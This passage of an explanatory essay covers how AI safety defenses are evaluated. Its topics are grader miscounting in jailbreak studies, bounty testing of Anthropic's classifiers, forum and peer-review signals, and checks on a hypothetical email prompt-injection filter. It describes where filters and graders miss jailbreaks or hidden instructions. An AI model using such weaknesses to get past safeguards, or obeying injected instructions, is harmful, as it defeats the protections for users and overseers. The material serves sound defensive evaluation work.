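Unlike an installation failure, a bug like SABRE's gives no warning, and even a small one can change a result. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling blank spaces in one attack's code lowered its measured success by 28%. In another experiment, they ran the same attack on the same model with several setups that a competent researcher might choose, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A difference in setup could therefore make a new defense with no effect appear to lower the rate from 85% to 71%.

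### Graders that miscount

Researchers also have to decide which responses count as successful attacks. A large test produces thousands of responses, so they usually use an automatic grader, often another language model.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked how well such graders agree with people. They collected 1,361 responses to harmful requests, most of them disguised with one of 17 jailbreak methods. Five people rated each response from harmless to fully harmful, and the team used the median rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results:

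| Grader | Average score minus human score | Correlation with people's ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Grading prompt from PAIR, an earlier jailbreak paper | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with a rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The simplest grader counts any answer without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer is nonsense. Its ranking of jailbreaks had a moderate negative correlation with people's ranking. Souly and colleagues' explanation, based on two further experiments, is that the jailbreaks that most often prevent a refusal also tend to make the model less capable, so its answers are less useful. An earlier paper had reported that one jailbreak worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce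 this, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

OpenAI's moderation filter erred in the opposite direction, scoring harmful responses too low. On responses that people considered at least partly harmful, its scores were off by an average of 0.76. Such filters are designed to detect offensive content, so they can miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded. Researchers who graded a defense with this filter would report far fewer failures than occurred.

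StrongREJECT, the grader that the team built, scores a response as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A willing but vague answer with ratings of 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.2. The search for refusal phrases would give it 1.

Both kinds of error affect a reported attack success rate:

measured rate = share of real successes caught × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

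Grading errors can make a weaker defense look better than a stronger one. If a defense lets through 20% of attack attempts and the grader catches a quarter of those with no false alarms, the measured attack success rate is 5%. If another defense lets through 1% and the grader catches 90% of those but also counts 6% of failed attempts as successes, the measured rate is about 7% (0.9% + 5.9%).

Souly and colleagues tested their own grader, StrongREJECT, but it has since done well in an outside comparison. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders on two sets of responses that people had labeled. StrongREJECT came second on both, matching the human labels on 89.5% and 93.0% of responses. A newer grader, JADES, came first with 92.3% and 95.2%, although its creators had assembled one of the two sets.

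A grader can agree with human judgments most of the time and still report many false successes. In the second set, people judged only 73 of 330 responses successful, so a grader that marked every response as failed would have been right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench grader was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that graders do little better than chance on the output of attacks. It uses 6,642 human labels, but the team labeled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, so four other graders were tested mostly on difficult cases, and the result doesn't show that graders fail on ordinary responses.

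The paper does show that a grader's flag can be weak evidence of a successful attack. People rated 5,205 of the flagged responses, or 78%, as harmless. (The paper gives 78% as the harmful share, apparently by mistake.) This is partly because the attacks make so many attempts. One makes up to 10,000 per request, so a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses would produce up to about ten false successes. Under a common scoring rule, one is enough to count the defense as beaten. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the team corrected for false alarms.

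Adding more graders didn't solve the problem. For some requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Why such tests have become harder

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models have made a difficult field harder. A typical test of an image classifier had precise rules: the attacker could change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, and succeeded if the classifier named the wrong object. Researchers still haven't solved that problem after a decade of work.

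An attack on a language model succeeds when it gets a "harmful" answer. Harmfulness has no formal definition, and the attacker can type anything. Computers could search efficiently for the worst change to an image, but when Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found better attacks on language models than automated searches did. A good adaptive test therefore needed skilled people, which made it expensive and hard to repeat.

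If a defense filters responses with a model similar to the one that grades it, both models may miss the same harmful answers. In the extreme case, a defense could use the grader itself as the filter and block every response that the grader would count as harmful. It would then get a perfect score even if it let through harmful responses that the grader misses.

Rando and colleagues discuss a more optimistic view, that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that protection may have improved on average, but see little improvement against the most skilled attackers.

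The critics are a small group. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the studies by Tramèr, Qi, Rando and Nasr and their colleagues, and also the paper on SABRE, so these are not five independent opinions. The reruns are stronger evidence than the opinions, because anyone with the published code and models can repeat the tests.

### What a beaten defense is still worth

Most people who misuse a model are not expert testers. If each attempt against a defense had a 1% chance of success and casual users gave up after ten, about 90% of them would fail, even if an expert could beat the defense within a day. The same defense would be a poor choice for an agent that reads incoming email, because an attacker can send thousands of messages at almost no cost.

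A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful to an attacker who needs expert help. When Anthropic's researchers applied two successful jailbreaks to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

Qi and colleagues accept that the defenses they examined may hinder some attackers. They object to claims broader than the tests behind them, and suggest following the example of companies that make safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

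### A defense that lasted

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that monitor conversations with a model and block those in which users seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a program, run with the security company HackerOne, that offered outsiders rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. No one found one in an estimated 4,720 hours of testing (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417 hours).

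Further testing of filters with the same design did find universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic built new versions in response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how each version did against testers who had eight target questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The paper called a strategy a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got such answers to more than five of the questions.

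| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Strategies that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheaper redesign | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is roughly ten months of full-time work for one person. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

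This is much better evidence than a fixed test, because people with a financial incentive kept changing their approach. The ranking of the versions is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between versions, and an automatic grader scored the answers.

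The program's terms limit what its results can show. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the more efficient redesign, but according to a footnote, experts outside the program found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also designed the filters, set the rules and published the results, although the testers came from outside.

The final version achieved its record while refusing few requests. In a month-long trial on real traffic that began in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the system in the 2025 paper.

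## Forum votes, conference acceptance and a new alignment journal

Readers who can't test a defense themselves often look at how many votes its paper got on a forum or whether a conference accepted it. Both signals reflect opinions of the work itself, so they are more likely than stars to track whether its claims are true.

### Research that skips peer review

A lot of safety research first appears as a preprint, a company report or a forum post. Some of it never goes to peer review, but there is no good count of how much.

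Speed is one reason, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has listed other reasons he hears from researchers outside universities: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy.

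Company reports often go through a different kind of review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but they describe selective reporting, which readers can't detect from the published reports.

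### How the votes work

A post's score on LessWrong, called karma, is the sum of its votes. Users also earn karma when others vote for what they write, and the more they have, the more their own votes count. The site's guide, by jimrandomh and others, gives these weights:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
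| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

This makes votes harder to fake than stars. Someone who opened 50 new accounts could add 50 points to a post, but four of the most established users could cancel that with strong downvotes. But it also means the score mostly reflects what long-standing members think.

The Alignment Forum is a more selective sister site for technical work, with a separate score based on its members' votes. To join, researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer notes that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

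For example, evhub (2025) argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models are mostly well aligned but that future ones are still a serious worry. By December 2026 the post had 416 points on LessWrong and 137 on the Alignment Forum. The 416 points could have come from 416 newcomers or from 26 people with the maximum vote, and the total alone doesn't show which.

LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate, discuss and vote on posts from the previous year. The delay gives them time to see which ideas proved useful. But the electorate is small, with 88 people voting on 116 posts in the *2019 Review*. The moderators planned to give more weight to the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma when choosing posts for a set of books. The two posts those 61 voters ranked highest were both about alignment.

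The site now shows a forecast of the review's result beside some posts. In early December 2026, a prediction market gave evhub's post a 25% chance of reaching the top fifty for 2025, despite its 416 points.

### Do votes predict later judgments?

Forum votes agree to some extent with later reviews. In LessWrong's first review, which covered 74 posts from 2018, the correlation between a post's karma and its review score was 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that users had voted down because of its author. At 0.36, a post two standard deviations above average in karma would, on average, land near the 76th percentile in the review. With only 74 posts, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.14 and 0.54.

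Results are similar for the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compared eight posts' karma with estimates of their impact and found a correlation of 0.4. With so few posts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from moderately negative to very strongly positive. The post also cites Nathan Young's figure of 0.47 for the relationship between posts' karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and their rank in a review of the forum's first decade.

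These correlations may overstate how well votes predict quality, because mostly the same people vote both times, they can see the earlier score, and they are more likely to have read high-karma posts. On the other hand, the first LessWrong review covered only nominated posts, and leaving out the posts that nobody liked would usually make the correlation lower than it is across the whole site.

The reviews are also about which posts were valuable, and a valuable post can be wrong. Finding out whether posts with higher karma are more likely to be correct would require experts who hadn't seen the scores to check a random sample of posts for errors.

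### Speed against insularity

The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have set up a journal or a conference instead, but that an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (quoted in Pablo, 2022).

Forum posts get public criticism quickly. The post by evhub has 100 comments, and anyone can read the objections and judge the replies, whereas journal reviewers' reports usually stay private. Even Transformer, which is mostly critical of the forums, says they host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues.

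Critics are more worried about who takes part. Many safety researchers and their funders live in the same few cities, work in the same buildings and are friends or partners, so Transformer warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. A forum of people who have all missed the same earlier paper can't point it out, however many of them comment. (Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety work.)

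The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that opened in 2026, say that a few papers on forums get deep scrutiny, but that experts often review only the most popular work.

A technical forum post with 15 points and no objections may be correct, or nobody qualified may have read it. A post with 400 points and a long argument in the comments has probably been checked more, but its score doesn't show who won the argument. Forums are worth reading for their speed, but critics are right that a forum score is a poor substitute for expert review.

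### What conference acceptance certifies

Acceptance at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS means a few researchers judged a paper new, sound and interesting enough to beat most other submissions. The main advantage of conference review over a forum is that reviewers have to read a paper whether or not it is popular.

Conference decisions also involve a lot of luck. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on about 23% of them. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment in 2014 had a similar result.

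Those two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23 papers in every 100. Committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on

2 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 35%

of them, so reviewing removed only about a third of the disagreement that pure chance would produce. Rejection is weak evidence too. Of the 77 papers in 100 that one committee rejected, the other accepted 11 or 12, or about one in seven.

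The reviewing was still informative. If each committee scored papers on a bell curve and accepted the best, these results would require a correlation of about 0.56 between the two committees' scores. If their errors were independent, each committee's score would correlate at about 0.75 (√0.56) with whatever both committees were looking for. That is a strong signal by the standards of this field, but what both were looking for may include clear prose or a fashionable topic as well as correctness. Reducing the score to a yes or no also discards much of the information.

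One cause of the disagreement may be that conferences must find thousands of reviewers at once. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which used to review papers the way conferences do, gave up its single annual deadline partly for this reason. Its editors said they had ended up assigning reviewers by availability, and not necessarily by expertise. The fixed decision date also left too little time for some papers, for example when a reviewer didn't submit a review.

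Reviewers also have little reason to try hard. Transformer describes reviewing in computer science as obligatory, difficult and unpaid, and says that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. The invented references in accepted papers suggest that many reviewers don't check the sources. A leading security conference also accepted SABRE, the defense with the faulty evaluation code, even though numbers in its tables looked impossible.

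The founders of the Alignment Journal add that machine-learning conferences favor short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding. If so, a careful conceptual paper on alignment may be rejected for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, announced a journal meant to combine the speed of a forum with the rigor of good peer review. Their central idea is that reviewers' attention is scarce and that the journal should pay for it.

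They already had some experience from ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on alignment called ILIAD, which offered payments to the reviewers of its proceedings. The Alignment Journal later published a tentative schedule with higher rates:

| Payment | ODYSSEY pilot | Tentative plan for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable review | $200 | $100 plus $20 per page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Double the acceptable rate |
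| Early delivery | None | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the public abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Average total per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

The pilot's average comes from 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus $100 for the abstract. Under the journal's plan, an acceptable review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early by the person who also writes the abstract would earn

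2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

The founders justify the expense by estimating that a typical paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so $3,000 for review would add 1.5% to 6%. The true overhead could be higher, because rejected papers need reviewers too. If the journal spent $3,000 on every paper it reviewed and accepted a third of them, review would cost $9,000 per published paper, or 4.5% to 18% of the cost of producing it. That could still be worthwhile if it stopped other researchers from spending months building on a mistake.

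The pilot provides little evidence that paying reviewers works. When the founders described it, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments. The first reports arrived promptly, which the founders say may be because of the conference's deadlines, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors afterwards.

### A public summary and open nomination

Readers learn almost nothing from a paper's acceptance about what the reviewers thought of it. The Alignment Journal therefore has one reviewer write a public abstract, now called a review summary, for each accepted paper. The reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who should read it.

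An example from the pilot shows how a reviewer's caveats can help a funder more than a score. Aryeh Brill's paper presented a mathematical model in which general capabilities emerge abruptly once an AI model reaches a certain size. Someone who read only the author's abstract might take this as a prediction about real systems. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explained that nothing in the mathematical model learns, that it leaves out training and the availability of data, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic.

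The summary is partly negotiated. Authors can ask for changes, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree with the reviewers and editors. Reviewers in the pilot were also instructed to describe specific flaws and avoid an overall verdict. Rejected papers get no summary, so the public won't learn what was wrong with them.

To find good reviewers, the journal lists papers under review on its website and lets any researcher nominate themselves or someone else. The founders think that interest in a paper strongly motivates people to review it well, and that forums benefit from this. Volunteers may be the authors' friends or rivals, but editors still choose among them, and the founders expect less bias than from the common practice of letting authors suggest reviewers.

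The journal keeps reviewers anonymous while they discuss a paper. If it accepts the paper, it publishes their names by default, which gives them some credit for good reviews and some embarrassment for bad ones. The founders admit that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected.

### Where the journal uses AI

Authors and reviewers may use AI as much as they like, but they remain responsible for what they submit. The Alignment Journal is also developing its own tools. Before a paper goes to reviewers, one tool would flag mistakes that an editor can confirm quickly. Another suggests reviewers, including people in other fields who work on the same problem under a different name. The journal may also buy AI reports from specialized services such as Refine, at $30 to $50 per paper. Reviewers would see these only after submitting their own reports, so that the AI reports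 don't influence theirs.

The best evidence on AI reviewing comes from AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one clearly labeled AI review. The reviews contained no score and cost less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, by the widest margin for spotting technical errors. They also complained of nitpicking and poor judgment about which papers mattered. Among reviewers, 46.6% said the AI had raised concerns that people would struggle to find, 49.4% said it had missed things that people would find, and only 13.8% said it had changed their assessment.

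AI can also improve the reviews that people write. For ICLR 2025, an AI system read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making vague criticisms specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Neither experiment shows how many of the papers' mistakes reviewers would have missed without AI.

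### What could go wrong

The founders of the Alignment Journal list several risks of paying reviewers:

- Reviewers may dispute an editor's judgment of their work, or suspect that favorable reviews earn more.
- Editors may be more generous to people they know.
- Other academics may see the journal as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.
- Some people can't accept payment, including most staff at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and foreign graduate students on education visas. The journal would offer to give their fee to a charity, which is a weaker incentive.

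Paying by the page also makes long papers more expensive to review, so an editor with a budget may favor short ones. The founders think this could be good, since long papers take more of a reviewer's time.

Favoritism is probably the most serious risk, because the field is small and the people who know enough to review a paper will often know its authors, the editors and the funders. When the founders published their plans, they had not settled a policy on conflicts of interest. The journal has since said that a member of its advisory board may serve as an ombudsman for complaints against the senior and managing editors.

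Money from AI companies would create another conflict. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, a reader asked what would happen if a company offered support to make its preferred kind of research more prestigious. A team member answered that the risk of bias would outweigh the value of such money, but that they would consider personal gifts from current or former employees.

MacKinlay and Riedel also accept that the project could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming a bottleneck for people seeking status. They have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. None of these measures whether the reviews are right, and authors may be most satisfied with reviewers who miss their mistakes. A better test would be to insert known errors into a few papers, with the authors' consent, and count how many the reviewers find.

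### The journal in late 2026

By early September 2026, the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors and enough philanthropic funding for its first year. It was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open to everyone in October. On October 22, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open.

At about that time, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers needed nine reviewers but had only three, and two papers had none. The journal had opened recently, so the shortage isn't a sign of failure, but it is too early to tell whether payment and open nomination attract good reviewers faster than a conference does.

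Even if the Alignment Journal succeeds, it will cover only part of safety research. Its editors want theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments whose importance doesn't depend on any particular model or dataset. They also welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems. They will normally reject benchmark papers without review, along with attack and defense papers that don't engage with theory, such as one presenting a filter whose only evidence is a low attack success rate.

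### What reviewers can find by reading

This scope suits peer review because a reviewer with enough time can check every step of a proof. Someone reviewing an experiment sees only a description of what happened and has to take most of it on trust.

A careful reviewer can still notice that an experiment's sample is too small for the conclusion, that the authors never ran an adaptive test, or that two numbers contradict each other. The Alignment Journal reports that when the medical journal *NEJM AI* tried AI reviewers on clinical trials, the AI reviewers flagged implausible justifications of sample sizes and incomplete descriptions of randomization that some human reviewers had missed.

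Other faults can't be detected from the text. If a bug had weakened the attacks on SABRE a little less, the tables might have looked normal. Readers also can't tell whether a team ran an experiment five times and reported the best run, or whether its automatic grader missed most of the harmful answers.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error, that half of these errors are visible in the text, and that each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of noticing a visible one. Two reviewers per paper would find 10 × (1 − 0.4²), or about 8, of the 20 errors. Five would find nearly all 10 visible errors, but no number of reviewers would find the 10 that can't be seen in the text.

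Tests of AI reviewers usually cover only errors that appear in a paper's text. The AAAI team planted errors in the text of 120 accepted papers and found that its system caught more of them than a single prompt to a language model did. The test didn't measure how the system would do with a paper that accurately reports the output of faulty code.

The Alignment Journal encourages authors to share code and data but doesn't require it, and says the public summary should warn readers when they haven't. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, a team member said there were no plans yet to accept replications of experiments, and suggested that these matter less in AI than in the physical sciences. The failed defenses are a strong argument against that view, since most of the failures were found only when someone ran new tests. The journal now invites refutations of published results,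 but an experiment that simply breaks a defense might still be out of scope because it lacks theory.

Running a paper's code need not cost much more than reviewing the paper. Chu and colleagues needed about eight hours per repository to check whether the example scripts worked. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would cost $800, slightly less than the pilot's spending on reviews and an abstract for each paper. Reproducing the main result would usually take longer, but part of a $3,000 budget could pay for someone to try.

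## How funders and researchers can check a defense before relying on it

Anyone thinking of funding or installing a defense can ask its developers for material that isn't in their paper, including the raw output of their tests. Several funders' published criteria are mostly about who the applicants are and what they plan to do.

### Where reputation enters funding decisions

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, said in a call for projects to improve high-stakes decisions that it would mainly consider how likely a project was to succeed and how much difference it would make. A realistic budget and relevant expertise would raise its confidence. Its examples of expertise included a technical background in machine learning, a relevant publication record, and a history of building or marketing apps that many people use.

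In a call for research on testing AI agents, the AI Safety Fund similarly asked for a track record in AI safety, academic degrees and previous publications. It also required applicants to explain how the wider scientific community would validate their findings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* include the team's ability to carry out the work, the project's importance and whether someone else would soon do it anyway.

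Personal recommendations can matter even more. The research organization FAR.AI said on its *Grantmaking* page that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts, because it had limited capacity to evaluate applications. Even a program with $12 million to give away can lack the time to judge strangers' work.

It makes sense to consider track record when a project is only a plan, but it is less useful for judging an existing defense. Requiring a relevant publication would not have ruled out any of the 12 defenses that outsiders retested in 2025, because the paper on each defense would count. Expert nominations may be better informed, but in a small field the experts often know the applicants.

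### Six checks, from cheap to costly

The checks below are for a defense that already exists. The costs are assumptions, based on a rate of $100 an hour.

| Check | Assumed cost | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin down the claim | $200 | A claim broader than the tests behind it | Whether the narrower claim is true |
| Run the code on a clean machine | $400 | Missing files, or results that differ from the paper's | A bug in the original code |
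| Grade a sample of outputs by hand | $700 | Mistakes by the automatic grader | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Have outsiders attack the defense | $8,000 | Weaknesses that prepared attacks miss | Weaknesses that take longer to find |
| Measure the cost to ordinary use | $700 | Harmless requests blocked, abilities lost | How much inconvenience users will accept |
| Repeat on newer models | $2,000 each time | Results that are out of date | Results for models not yet released |

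Latch, a hypothetical defense, reads incoming email and removes hidden instructions before an AI agent sees them. Its developers tested it against 500 prepared attacks, 5 of which succeeded, and claimed in their paper that Latch "stops 99% of prompt injections".

A precise claim needs a threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what they know, how often they can try and what counts as success. Every test in the Latch paper used a single English email without attachments, written by someone who didn't know about the filter, so the 99% figure applies only to those conditions. A company that receives invoices as attachments could stop checking the defense at this point, having spent $200.

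Developers can make a defense easier to check by listing what their tests left out. Yu and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak benchmark whose developers state that it doesn't cover manipulation over several messages, which helps users judge whether a model is ready for release.

**The code.** A clean machine is one without the developers' own files and software. The $400 pays for about four hours of one person's time, roughly what each tester spent per repository in the audit by Chu and colleagues. One person is usually enough. In the audit, a junior and a senior tester worked independently and, judging by their agreement statistics, reached the same verdict on about 22 of the 24 repositories with code.

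Latch's code fails at first because the instructions don't name a library version. After two hours of repairs, it reproduces the paper's result of 5 successful attacks out of 500. The funder now knows where the number came from, but any bug that weakened the attacks in the original run would have weakened them in this one too.

**The outputs.** The sample has to include attacks that the grader marked as failures, since those are where missed successes would be. Two people read all 5 recorded successes and a random 100 of the 495 recorded failures, without seeing the grader's verdicts. At two minutes each, this takes them seven hours in total. They agree that the 5 successes are real, but also find that 4 of the 100 "failures" succeeded. The estimated attack success rate is

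(5 + 0.04 × 495) / 500 ≈ 5%,

which is five times the published figure. With a sample of 100, the true rate for these attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

Running more benchmarks is a poor substitute for an outside attack. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 33 search for new examples of risks researchers already understand, and two look for risks nobody had foreseen.

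The funder hires two testers for a week each, neither connected to the developers. By the second day, 30% of their emails get past Latch. The developers repair it, and two new testers then spend another 80 hours without getting an email past it.

How reassuring is that? Suppose that successful attacks turn up at random, on average once every *T* hours of work. The chance of finding none in 80 hours is

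e^(−80/*T*).

If experts need an average of about 27 hours to find a weakness, an 80-hour test has a 5% chance of finding nothing. The test is therefore good evidence against weaknesses that experts would find in a few days, but weak evidence against harder ones. Testers of Anthropic's latest classifiers found one serious weakness in about 1,736 hours. At that rate, an 80-hour test would find nothing 95% of the time.

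**Effect on ordinary use.** Suppose a company gets 10,000 emails a day, of which 10 are attacks, and the repaired Latch stops all 10 but also blocks 2% of the rest. It would block about 200 legitimate emails a day, so about 95% of the emails it blocks would be harmless. Staff would probably switch it off within a week. If it blocked 0.05% of legitimate emails, the share of requests that Anthropic's classifiers flagged in a trial, it would block about five a day.

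The funder should also compare how well the agent does its work with and without the defense, in case Latch makes the agent safer only by making it less capable.

A year later, the company replaces the model behind its agent. The new model may obey a hidden instruction that the old one ignored, so the developers should rerun the prepared attacks, the outsiders' attacks, and the test of ordinary use. If the developers have since trained Latch on the outsiders' attacks, rerunning those attacks won't show whether it stops unfamiliar ones, so the company needs new testers.

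### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that the funder is considering a $200,000 grant to develop Latch further. The first five checks cost $10,000 in total. Assume that there is a 50% chance that the defense fails and that the checks catch 80% of failures. The expected spending avoided is

0.5 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $80,000,

or $70,000 after paying for the checks. All of these figures are assumptions, and the 50% matters most. With no false alarms, the checks would pay for themselves as long as the chance of failure was above 6.25%.

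But checks can also reject a defense that works, for example because the testers installed it wrongly. The funder then keeps the $200,000 but loses whatever the defense would have been worth. Let *p* be the chance that the defense fails, *d* the share of failures the checks catch, *f* the share of working defenses they wrongly reject, *G* the grant, *V* the value of a working defense and *C* the cost of checking. If a failed defense is worth nothing, then

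net gain = *p* × *d* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × (*V* − *G*) − *C*.

If a working defense is worth $600,000, each false alarm costs $400,000, and the net gain is:

| Working defenses wrongly rejected | 50% chance of failure | 20% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $70,000 | $22,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| 20% | $30,000 | −$42,000 |
| 35% | $0 | −$90,000 |

If the chance of failure is 50%, checking is no longer worth the money once the false alarm rate reaches 35%. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the same is true once the chance of failure falls below 25%. The table assumes that the funder would otherwise make the grant, which makes sense here if the chance of failure is below two-thirds. It also assumes that the funder rejects every defense that the checks flag. A funder who instead ignored an unreliable result would lose at most the $10,000 spent on checking.

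A second look at flagged defenses is worth the money. In the case with a 50% chance of failure and 10% false alarms, the checks flag a defense 45% of the time. A $2,000 second look at each flagged defense therefore costs an average of $900 per defense checked, and it could save most of the $20,000 lost to false alarms.

In the same case, a defense that passes still has an 18% chance of failing (0.10 / 0.55). That may be low enough to justify a research grant, but a company that would lose millions of dollars if the defense failed should keep testing.

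Small grants justify less checking. If a working defense is always worth three times the grant, the full $10,000 set of checks pays for itself only on grants above about $33,000. The three cheapest checks cost $1,300 together, so a funder can run them first and pay outside attackers to test only the defenses that pass.

### Getting someone else to do the work

Some conferences award an artifact badge to papers whose results they have reproduced. The badge can replace the code check if the code and the services it depends on haven't changed since. A missing badge means little, because taking part is usually optional.

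AI agents can do some of the work of getting code to run. A success is easy to confirm from the output, but a failure may only mean that the agent wasn't good enough. So it makes sense to let an agent try first and have people work on the code it couldn't get running.

Warnings from an agent that only reads the code are harder to use, because their value depends on how often the agent flags working code. Suppose half of all repositories are broken and the agent flags 90% of those, roughly the rate in *ReproRepo*. If it also flags 10% of the working ones, a flagged repository has a 90% chance of being broken. If it flags 60% of the working ones, that chance falls to 60%, hardly better than the 50% for any repository. Trying the agent on 20 repositories known to work would give a rough estimate of how often it flags working code.

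Bounties can buy much more testing than a funder could afford by the hour, because they pay only for successful attacks. At $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours that outsiders spent on Anthropic's latest classifiers would have cost $173,600, nearly all of the imagined grant. But an unclaimed bounty may just mean that nobody tried, so the organizers need to record hours and attempts, as Anthropic did.

Open Philanthropy has also offered direct funding for outside checks. Its call for proposals, which closed in April 2025, covered better model access for external evaluators, auditing that others can verify, and research on how evaluation results can be misleading. A funder without such a program could reserve 5% of each grant, or $10,000 of a $200,000 grant, for a test by people the applicants don't choose.

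### What outsiders learn from private evidence

A defense could pass all six checks and still not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on chats with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic had first released models with these filters in May 2025. Outsiders wouldn't have found this gap by attacking the filters, because finding it takes access to the company's internal records.

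METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had some of that access. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low". It based this estimate on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less pervasive misalignment.

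*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the internal version of the report, which was redacted for the public. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

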